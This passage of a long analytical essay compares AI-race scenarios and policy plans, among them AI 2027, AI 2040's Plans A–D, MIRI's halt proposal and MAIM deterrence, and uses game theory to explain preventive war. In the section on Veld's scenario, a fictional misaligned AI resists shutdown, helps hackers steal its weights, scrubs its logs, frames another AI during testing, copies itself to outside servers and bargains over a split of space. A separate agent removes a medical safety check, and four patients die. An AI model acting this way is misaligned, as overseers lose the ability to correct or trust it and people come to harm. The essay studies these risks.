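Davidson asked why a misaligned AI would bargain with other AIs when it could inform on them to humans for a reward. He argued that people's promises are more believable because they have courts and contracts, while an AI that is plotting to seize power has shown that it breaks promises. By this logic, DeepCent-2 could have told Beijing about Safer-4's offer and asked for a better one. Finnveden thought humans were unlikely to credibly offer an AI a large part of all future resources. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, said that humans couldn't enforce or check any deal with a superintelligence.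 Beijing also might not be able to deliver any share of space it promised, because the United States is stronger.

Harms expects both governments to sign a deal on the new chips but secretly carry on with their research. If one stopped and went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, people who opposed the pause would take the models to other countries and continue the research there. He thinks only a worldwide moratorium could work, and that it would be extremely hard to arrange.

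Yet Harms thinks a treaty between the United States and China in 2028 is plausible, and that superintelligences could probably design a successor that divides resources fairly between them. He wrote this about the race ending, in which misaligned AIs already make most of the decisions. His doubts are about the months before that, when people still have to notice the danger, agree to stop and keep their word.

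### A version in which Agent-4 fights back

The AI Futures Project tested two of these objections in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written by Steven Veld. In this version, OpenBrain's two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Veld also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

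Competition brings powerful AI onto the market sooner, because the companies need the money. NeuroMorph's agent updates a hospital network's medication software and removes a safety check to make the software faster, although it knows that patients could get overdoses. Four people in intensive care die. Congress orders the companies to hand over their models for security testing and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Its research helps Elaris build an aligned model, Elara-3.

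In September 2027, Agent-4 realizes that OpenBrain may discover its plans. It does much of the company's cybersecurity work, which allows it to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and to cover their tracks. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, agrees to cooperate with the copy. The memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious. The human experts find the results ambiguous, but the White House decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down. DeepCent also freezes its copies. By then Agent-4 has sent other copies of itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

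The United States has fallen behind China. Elaris has taken over NeuroMorph, and the President makes OpenBrain sell Elaris most of its compute. In November, Agent-4 publishes itself on the internet so that any government with enough chips can run it. It tells the leaders of several dozen countries that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

Washington's response resembles Amodei's entente. Washington offers other countries a share of 15% of America's AI compute and access to Elara-3 if they let American auditors inspect their large data centers. Its closest allies also get votes on some of the Oversight Committee's most important decisions. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start using Agent-4. They think an AI running on borrowed American compute would leave them dependent on the United States, whereas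 they can run Agent-4 themselves.

Agent-4 soon controls weapons in several of these countries. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States doesn't stop developing AI. The Americans have just regained the lead and are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 advises them to negotiate, because the AIs influencing the other governments don't fear retaliation as people do.

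Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, had hoped for a war that would let them take over. When the Americans respond with restraint, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets Earth and the remaining 25% of space for the United States and its allies. The governments sign a public arms-control treaty. As in *AI 2027*, a jointly designed Consensus-1 will enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space, which only the top of the American government knows about.

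Making enough of the new chips takes almost a year. For the first few months, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The economy is in disarray, and people put up with stifling surveillance. Once the large data centers have tamper-resistant monitoring devices, they gradually come back online, though AI research stays banned. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and the treaty replaces the ban on AI progress with a speed limit. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

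The political settlement is therefore much the same as in *AI 2027*, but the aligned AI gives up far more. Safer-4 got most of space, while Elara-3 gets a quarter, although its side would probably have won a war. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to prevent deaths and, like the people it represents, prefers a small share to a risk of losing everything. Shortly before the talks, Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over at only 10%. If they cared only about their average share, and a failed attempt would leave them with nothing, any offer above 10% would have been worth accepting. They got 75% because the other side was so afraid of war. An aligned AI may get worse terms than a ruthless one of the same strength.

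The ending still depends on someone having an aligned AI. Veld argues that this becomes more likely with more companies, though he is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Suppose each of three companies had an independent 30% chance. At least one would then succeed with probability

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

but at least one would fail with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, so the world would almost certainly have a misaligned AI to deal with too. (The 30% is invented.) Nor would the chances really be independent. As one commenter on Buterin's essay pointed out, even hundreds of companies would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. Whatever misleads one company could mislead them all.

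In his comments on Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo conceded that the slowdown ending was flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He found Veld's story a bit too fast and optimistic, and thought that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out. Veld says that the deal could plausibly have collapsed. He followed the branch in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out.

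Veld was surprised to arrive at nearly the same ending as *AI 2027*. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something real or his own lack of imagination, since he took Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario. Two *AI 2027* authors also helped him choose what happens. The agreement between the two stories is therefore weak evidence that a real race would end this way.

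The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* changes the story much more, because governments make their deal before anyone has won. *AI 2040* says that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without that deal. Under the agreement, companies in several countries develop AI slowly. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should publish everything except the models themselves, so that outsiders can check their safety work. Rodriguez and Cox say that the plan keeps the whole process reversible, and that *AI 2027* ends in either extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". The second phrase is a harsh description of the slowdown ending, but it is close to Buterin's complaint. Kokotajlo calls the new plan only the least bad one he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *#253*.

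### What a good forecasting record can test

The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%", a respectable result for such a detailed forecast. If the whole schedule from April 2025 stretched evenly, the July 2028 deal would move to about April 2030 at the lower figure and August 2029 at the higher one. The slowdown may not be even, however, because most of the acceleration in the scenario comes later.

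It is no evidence for the treaty, though. The race and slowdown endings share every event up to the committee's vote in October 2027. Any success or failure in predicting 2025 therefore counts equally for both. If E stands for the 2025 results, then

P(E | slowdown) = P(E | race)

and learning E can't change the odds between the two endings. A good record might raise confidence that AI will become powerful soon, which both endings need. It gives no information about whether OpenBrain's alignment method works or what China's leaders will sign.

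The predictions also come from different kinds of reasoning. The team could extend measured trends to predict compute and AI abilities, but it predicted the AIs' goals by listing possibilities and choosing one. Lifland recalls giving the goals it chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team had no past cases from which to predict the terms of a deal between two superintelligences.

Bets on the scenario have the same limitation. The AI Futures Project complained in *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* that most of the bets it was offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Jan Kulveit made a broader bet. He wins $100 if *AI 2027* turns out less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and pays $800 if it doesn't. The judges will consider events up to April 2028, three months before the AIs in the story make their deal.

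## Policy scenarios in which winning or subduing China is one option

*AI 2027* and its rewritten versions each follow one course of events to its end. Governments have to choose a course without knowing how it will end, so some policy researchers have written sets of scenarios in which an American victory is one option among several. These researchers describe the resulting settlement only briefly, but they also consider what Washington would have to do to China to win and what it could do instead.

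### A new 1990s or a second Cold War

Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report for the American research organization RAND. The futures differ in how centralized AGI development is and in who gains power from it. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarizes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States, and everyone else trails. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt several actors' AGI projects.

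"The New '90s" comes closest to a winner's settlement, and its name recalls Amodei's "eternal 1991". But American dominance in the real 1990s didn't last. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, China kept its government and grew quickly, and within about 20 years both were openly challenging the United States again. To turn such dominance into a lasting settlement, the leader would have to stop its rivals from recovering, which they would resist much harder than coming second.

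The link between centralized development and American power also depends on which country has the central project. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes first.

"The Corked Bottle" ends the race without a winner, but it depends on a survivable accident that is serious enough to frighten every government. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 persuaded Amodei to ask for slower progress, but not for a halt.

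A government that can't tell which future is coming might try to prepare for all of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND, recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient, find ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as it can. They don't recommend winning the race or slowing it down. Their strategy makes sense if a country can come second and still defend itself, but if the winner could disarm everyone else, as Aschenbrenner expects, resilience would mostly delay that outcome.

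### An American monopoly or an agreed halt

In May 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. One is a "Light-Touch" world much like today's. In another, "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by deterrence, an idea close to "mutual assured AI malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. The researchers prefer the fourth, in which countries build an "Off Switch" together and later use it for an agreed "Halt".

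The National Project begins like Aschenbrenner's, but it ends without his offer to China. The United States gains unilateral control, so it doesn't need China's agreement or a believable offer to secure it. But to enforce that control, American agencies would have to know what the large computer clusters in a nuclear-armed country were doing and be able to stop it.

The Off Switch consists of the technical tools, laws and institutions that countries would need to restrict dangerous AI. Governments could build it before they agreed on when to use it, so a president who thought the danger was exaggerated could still support it as insurance.

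Later that year, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, drafted an agreement for such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People would keep the safe AI they already had. The agreement relies heavily on verification because the two countries don't trust each other.

Scher and colleagues list dangers that help explain why MIRI prefers a halt to a victory: human extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability, and misuse by malicious actors. A National Project might well reduce misuse, since fewer people could get hold of the most powerful AI. But it would leave less time for alignment and give every other power a reason to fear the United States.

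Like a halt, a monopoly would require someone to find the world's large computing clusters and check how their owners use them. Under an agreement to halt, inspectors have permission to enter, and they check American data centers too. The National Project would have to do this work against the will of other governments, after solving alignment in a hurry. A weakness of the halt is that its members must comply until alignment is solved, and nobody knows how long that would take.

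### Plan B, from sabotage to the brink of war

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an American attempt to subdue China in more detail. It recommends one plan and sketches four others. Most of the plans' letters come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which arranged plans by how much political will they need. Greenblatt's Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading company has only two to nine months, and under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little compute.

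Greenblatt's Plan B sounds much like the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt later wrote with five co-authors, describes how the United States might get such a lead by sabotaging China. The website calls this plan "Fight China", and the appendix calls it "Sabotage".

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) recounts the story, which branches off in 2029 when the president announces an American-led coalition. Countries that join and follow the rules will get access to the best AI and share in its benefits, while "Nations that don't will become our adversaries". The government merges the researchers, compute and algorithms of the major American labs into one project under the president's ultimate control. Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is following its own rules, but they never get a satisfying answer because Washington won't let foreign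 inspectors into its data centers.

China and Russia stay out of the coalition. The two sides begin with cyberattacks and move on to physical sabotage. By 2031, after two years of sabotage, American analysts still expect China to reach superintelligence by the end of the year, so the president's advisers press for one of two choices. The United States can remove the remaining limits on its own AIs and hand control to them before anyone knows whether they are safe, or it can escalate toward war.

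In *AI 2040*, each country escalates because it fears that the other will win the AGI race, and the paper presents neither as the villain. A footnote adds that both militaries would be preparing to attack under any of the plans, including Plan A.

The authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B, according to Hamamoto. The plan might allow a longer slowdown than a company could manage alone if the government carried it out well. Even then, they consider it "significantly worse" than either a verified deal or a complete shutdown, mainly because of the risk of war. They also fear that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The country would then face all the dangers of the present race, with more power in the president's hands and an earlier conflict.

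This fear seems reasonable. A president who has risked war to get ahead of China will find it hard to explain why American developers should now slow down. In *AI 2027*, the President decides to race while sabotage is working and his lead is growing.

*AI 2040* also criticizes the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, to which it refers readers for the rest of its Plan C. In that plan, the leading American lab pauses shortly before AI can do all of the lab's research. Competitors then catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety and still stay ahead of China. *AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months would leave the safety teams too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

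Estimates of how likely misaligned AIs are to take over under Plan C vary widely. Larsen and Kokotajlo say about 70%, Lifland and Dean about 50%, Halstead about a third and Greenblatt about 20%. The first four co-wrote *AI 2027*, and their estimates apply to a path like that scenario's hopeful ending.

### Why the team would make a deal first

Plan A begins in the same year as Plan B. The president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts, partly because its leaders fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. For the first year, both countries pause all new training. Owners of large data centers declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Research then resumes slowly, with almost all of it open to outsiders.

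The United States gets 35% of the world's compute and robots, China gets 20%, and all other countries together get 45%. China's leaders know these terms when they sign, whereas in *AI 2027* they see only a decoy treaty.

Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, and the table gives his median estimates as Hamamoto reports them. The second column is the time from AI that automates programming to AI that could take over the world. The last column is the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

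| Plan | Time | AIs don't take over | Great future | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | about 2 years with cyberattacks alone, 3 with physical force | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation, no sabotage | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: a company spends its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
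| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, only in the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The figures are guesses by people who recommend Plan A, but they show where its supposed advantage comes from.

If AIs don't take over, the chance of a great future is 58% under Plan A (the 42% overall chance divided by the 72% chance of no takeover) and 50% under Plan B (25% divided by 50%). These figures are fairly close, so most of the difference between the plans comes from alignment, and less from whether one country ends up in charge.

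Plan A does better on alignment because it allows far more work. Lifland expects safety researchers to put in about a million years of work under Plan A and only 200 under Plan D, and to use 200,000 times as much computing power under Plan A. He also estimates that Plan B gives one or two years more than the race, but it risks war. His figures include no comparable gain from American regulation, though he estimates that it makes a great future as likely as sabotage does.

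China might refuse the deal, of course. If q is the chance that it accepts, and a refusal leads straight back to the race, the chance that AIs don't take over is

0.72q + 0.25(1 − q)

This is higher than Plan B's 50% only if q is above 53%. If the United States would instead respond to a refusal with the domestic regulation of Plan C+, the 0.25 becomes 0.45, and the offer is better than sabotage as soon as q is above 19%. And if Plan B is still possible after a refusal, the offer costs only the time it takes. (The calculation treats 72% as the figure once China has agreed, though Lifland's estimate may already allow for some deals that break down.)

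The order in which Washington tries negotiation and sabotage matters. It could turn to sabotage if negotiations failed, but after two years of sabotage China would have little reason to trust any American offer. Trust is also a reason why the deal should come before victory. While both countries can still lose, each has something to offer the other, but a winner would no longer need the loser's consent, and only its own restraint would hold it to its promises.

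The authors take a complete shutdown, their Plan S, more seriously than any kind of victory, and think it might be better than Plan A. Plan S resembles MIRI's halt. They still recommend Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within about a decade. Alignment researchers would have made less progress by then because they would have had only older AIs to study. A hidden project would also be more dangerous under a shutdown, because nobody else would be developing AI that could stay ahead of it.

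According to Plan A's own estimates, governments will probably never adopt it, and if they do, there is still a 19 to 30% chance that misaligned AIs take over. By the time Kokotajlo discussed the plan with Lawfare, he had already changed his mind about how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

### Verifying a deal and getting governments to sign one

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that large data centers, chip factories and power plants are relatively easy to observe, and that some cooperation with China is possible. But he thinks the plan shows that inspectors could count the chips and then assumes that governments would let them do so for a decade.

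*AI 2040* describes a mechanism it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each superpower builds its new data centers within easy reach of the other, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy them first. Both countries would therefore lose their new compute by cheating.

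Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with interests of their own, and that the plan treats them as convenient pieces of land. He also doubts the arrangement would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works because submarines and hidden missiles survive a first strike, so neither side has to act at the first sign of danger. A data center within the enemy's reach can't survive one, so a false alarm would push its owner to destroy it and the other side to seize it. A mistake would be less terrible because it would destroy hardware rather than lives, but that might also make leaders less careful to avoid one.

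Even a modest yearly risk adds up over such a long period. If the deal had a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance that it would last from 2029 to 2040 would be

0.95¹¹ ≈ 57%

At 10% a year, it would be about 31%. (Both rates are invented.) The timing of a failure also matters. By 2035 the world has AI as good as the top human experts and vastly more chips than in 2029, so countries that resumed racing then would start much closer to superintelligence. For this reason, the proposal includes a self-destruct switch in every data center, but the switches help only if governments use them when the temptation to keep the data centers is strongest.

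Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of *AI 2040*, shares part of this worry. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. According to Hamamoto, Alexander thinks the greatest danger is that the countries go so slowly that the deal collapses first. Successive treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander also estimates that about 1.5% of chips might escape tracking. The team calculates that a cheater would need more than ten years to turn the untracked chips into a decisive advantage, which also limits how long the deal can last.

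Other readers doubt that politicians would even begin. One of them, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, pointed out that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. The plan needs a president who believes that superintelligence is coming and that only a deal with Beijing can control it. The commenter asked why a president who believed this would leave the technology with private companies when the government could take them over. Nationalization would be popular, and the Defense Production Act offers a legal basis. But it is also the first step of Plan B, the sabotage plan, so the political pressure that makes a deal possible could lead to sabotage instead.

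The plan also requires China to want a deal. In an online discussion, one of the plan's defenders conceded that the argument for China's agreement would be much weaker if China caught up, or if its leaders didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. If China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to agree, because the country that is falling behind generally wants a deal more, but the leading country would still have to want one too. The best time for an agreement may be while each government thinks it could lose, and a clear American lead would end that period.

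The team's main reply is that it never claimed the plan was likely. In its announcement, it calls Plan A only "plausible enough to aim for". Alexander presents the plan as a minimum against which voters can judge politicians' proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects most people to remember only a few points, such as slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring compute, but he still thinks the details deserve serious work.

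This only partly answers Friedman. The paper gives Plan B no more than a 15% chance of happening either, so low odds alone don't count in favor of sabotage. But he is right that good verification can't create the will to use it. The December 2027 talks in *AI 2027* fail partly because that will is missing.

The team has since moved toward steps the United States could take alone. In August 2026 it suggested starting with domestic regulation and extending it abroad later. It argued that slowing American labs would also slow China, which would have fewer advanced American models and algorithms to copy. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading labs spend about half their compute on AI research, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly. He also gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. In *AI 2040*, the president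 makes the offer to China in 2029, which could easily be too late by Kokotajlo's estimate.

### Attacking from behind

In Plan B, the United States sabotages China to keep or widen its lead. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers attacks by the country that is losing. The report assumes that AGI exists or is close, and follows the rivalry through four phases. At first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is about to get it, then only one has it, and finally both do.

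Stokes doesn't think that AGI would automatically make either country dominant. Its owner would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence more efficiently than by other means, and might fail. He also thinks China isn't clearly racing. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but it isn't the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

The report drew attention mostly for its discussion of what the country without AGI could do. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the passage. The trailing country could try to sabotage the leader's systems through insiders or hacking. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", since countries already tolerate a good deal of hacking. He calls missiles and bombs "the final option" and the most dangerous one. He says bombing would cross a threshold that the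 United States and China have never crossed.

In the CNAS report, Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse the situation to find out when and how they could intervene against a Chinese AGI project, though headlines presented this as a call to bomb China. He also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China develops it first. At an online event, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such attacks.

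That intelligence may be impossible to get. Stokes himself warns that AGI might not arrive at a single moment or be visible to outsiders, and TechRadar asks how anyone would confirm that China had it. By the time the United States had proof, China might already be using its AI to defend itself, but acting on suspicion could start a war with a nuclear power over a system that turned out to be ordinary.

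The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Съветник на Обама*, complains that the report doesn't weigh how China would probably respond to bombing. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to use the report as a plan. TechRadar objects that Stokes's reasoning would serve China equally well. If a country may attack to stop a rival from getting AGI first, China could claim the same right against American data centers, and it has more reason to consider doing so because the United States is ahead.

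An American lead therefore doesn't remove the danger that Stokes describes. It only changes which country has to decide whether to attack.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, called talk of such attacks "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed CNAS's close ties to the US government and warned that the think tank's ideas could become policy. An editorial is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis, but it shows that they can read American contingency plans. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China, with AGI on the agenda. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up further talks, where Chinese diplomats can ask about the strikes.

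## What theory predicts a rival would do

Plan B and the strikes that the CNAS report discusses could both start a war that would leave each side far worse off than a compromise would. Political scientists have long asked why governments fight even when they know this, and one of their answers applies closely to a race for superintelligence.

### Why a better deal may be out of reach

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some way of dividing it would leave both better off than fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a country called Strongland that has an 80% chance of beating its rival, Weakville. If they split what they are disputing roughly 80 to 20, each gets what it could expect from a war, without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries don't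 always do this. He argued that the lack of a world government to stop them from using force isn't enough to explain why they fail to reach a deal both would prefer to war.

Fearon's first main reason for war is bluffing. Each government knows its own strength and determination better than its opponent does and may gain by exaggerating them, so each can misjudge what the other will accept. His second is the commitment problem. Both governments may know which deal they want, but one will soon be strong enough to break it, and no court can enforce the deal.

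*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that commitment problems explain wars that bluffing can't. Throughout the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler. Britain fought after most of the uncertainty had gone, because it had learned that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give.

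Some proposals aim to make an AI race safer by making it more open. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead. If so, a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Openness could well prevent a war that starts from a mistake, but not one that starts because a government correctly sees that its rival is about to become overwhelmingly strong.

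### A worked case

Suppose that everything the two countries are competing for is worth 1, with today counting for 10% of that and the future for 90%. A war now would destroy a fifth of the total and leave the leader with 0.50 on average and the rival with 0.30. Once the leader has superintelligence, it could win almost certainly and at hardly any cost, so a war would then be worth 0.98 to the leader and 0.02 to the rival. (All these figures are invented.)

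The leader would like to avoid a war now, so it offers the rival everything today. But it can't credibly offer more than 0.02 of the future, because by then it could simply take the rest. Peace is therefore worth at most

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118

to the rival, which expects 0.30 from a war and attacks. This is a bad result for both. If the rival kept 0.30 permanently and the leader 0.70, the rival would do as well as it does by fighting, and the leader would do 0.20 better. The leader would gladly sign such a deal today, but the rival has no reason to believe that the leader would keep it.

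Powell's general condition is that war breaks out if power shifts by more than the two sides save by not fighting. Here the leader's prospects in a war rise from 0.50 today to 0.9 × 0.98, or 0.882, after allowing for the wait. That shift of 0.382 is larger than the 0.20 the two sides save by not fighting. If the same shift took decades, each year's change would be small, and the leader could compensate the rival gradually. The fast takeoff that gives the winner its decisive advantage therefore also tempts the rival to attack preventively.

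A believable promise would reverse the result. If the leader could commit to leaving the rival at least 0.30 both now and later, peace would be worth at least 0.30 to the rival, and it would have no reason to attack. If the rival received everything today, it would need only (0.30 − 0.10)/0.9, or about 0.22, of the future. The treaty-enforcing AI in *AI 2027* is meant to make such promises possible. But the rival needs the guarantee before the leader pulls away, and it has to trust the AI that provides it.

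Fear of nuclear war could also reverse the result. The rival's 0.30 doesn't include the damage from nuclear retaliation, and peace becomes the better choice once the expected damage is more than 0.182. If a nuclear war would cost the rival five times as much as everything at stake in the race, a 4% chance of one would be enough to deter it. The rival can also probably hold on to much more than 0.02 after the race if its nuclear weapons still work and can destroy the leader's cities.

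Powell finds the same problem when two sides bargain over something that is a source of power. Fearon had shown that a country can make a long series of small concessions without a war, even though each one weakens it a little. Bargaining can break down if a single concession weakens it a lot, as giving up a mountain pass might. Handing over a country's only large cluster of AI chips could have the same effect, so an agreement should be easier to reach if both sides remove their chips in small steps.

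### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to people who want the United States to race. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* defends neither assumption and considers only what would follow if both were true.

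Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it increased military power suddenly, since other countries could keep up with a gradual improvement, and if it could defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. But a Chinese government that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman note that this hope makes an attack more likely, because China wouldn't have to choose between surrender and all-out nuclear war.

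They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence can do, but that contradicts one of the assumptions. The leader might keep the project secret, but it is probably too big to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a close race. This last case is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead he wants would remove China's hope of winning, and with it its reason to wait.

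A country that avoids war still has to control the AI it builds. An AI that can defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own country if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who command it would have the same power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that informed governments would rather all hold back than win the race. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side races only because it expects the other to.

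Invented scores show how this game differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both countries at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If the other side holds back with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q). Restraint is better when q is above one half, so inspections that make each side reasonably confident that the other is holding back could end the race. If racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the two governments would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The President in *AI 2027* seems to think he is in one, because he expects to control what OpenBrain builds.

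Researchers also disagree about whether inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman say that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary uses of AI and would have few ties to the rest of the economy, and that arms control has worked best under those conditions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say nearly the opposite about AI in general, because its military and civilian uses often look identical and inspectors would have to see military and economic secrets that no government wants to show. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Both pairs could be right if a superintelligence project were a separate facility. The project would be much harder to recognize if a company trained its most advanced AI in the data centers that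 serve its customers.

*The Manhattan Trap* is less persuasive to someone who accepts only part of the case for racing. Two rival governments might each think a decisive advantage is 20% likely. One might race as insurance, while the other decides that a 20% chance isn't worth a war with a nuclear power. Neither would be irrational, and the race could go on for years. The danger of war would grow as evidence for a decisive advantage came in.

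### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that a country would sabotage a rival that was close to dominating it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they hope to turn this into a source of stability called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training and could escalate to bombing data centers, which are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. If every government expects this, none will try to build superintelligence alone. AI development would then have to slow down and proceed on terms that the other powers could accept, which would give researchers more time to work on alignment. To make the threat work, they want the United States to prepare to carry out sabotage and to make clear how it would escalate.

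Many critics doubt that the threat is believable. A government that bombs a nuclear power's data centers risks massive retaliation, and Stokes warned that AGI may arrive too gradually to provide an obvious trigger for an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a reply in which David Abecassis of MIRI asked what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence.

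Another difficulty is that the trailing country has less to lose than the leader. Karl Mueller of RAND, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, compares it to a chess player who is glad to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The trailing country might accept the destruction of its own data centers if it could destroy the leader's. That makes its threat more believable, which MAIM needs, but it also makes an actual attack more likely, because the leader can't deter the trailing country by threatening the same damage in return.

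The history of missile defense gives some reason to doubt that countries would attack at all. A perfect missile shield would also destroy a rival's deterrent. When the United States left the treaty that restricted such shields, Russia developed weapons that could get around them, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, rather than bombing the American radars. A country might respond to AI in the same way, by making its deterrent harder to defeat.

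Supporters of MAIM can reply that countries will consider sabotage anyway, so it is safer to prepare for it in a way everyone understands than to improvise in a crisis. They can add that sufficiently disruptive cyberattacks would make bombing unnecessary. And China could offer to give up its threat of sabotage in exchange for inspections of American data centers, so MAIM might lead to the kind of verified deal that *AI 2040* recommends.

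*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten each other with preventive war to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In the worked case, though, the weaker rival would still need to know what assurance could hold once the stronger side no longer had to keep it.

### How much time bombing would buy

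Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But both MAIM and the worked case depend on whether an attack could stop a superpower's AI program, which is much harder than damaging a few buildings.

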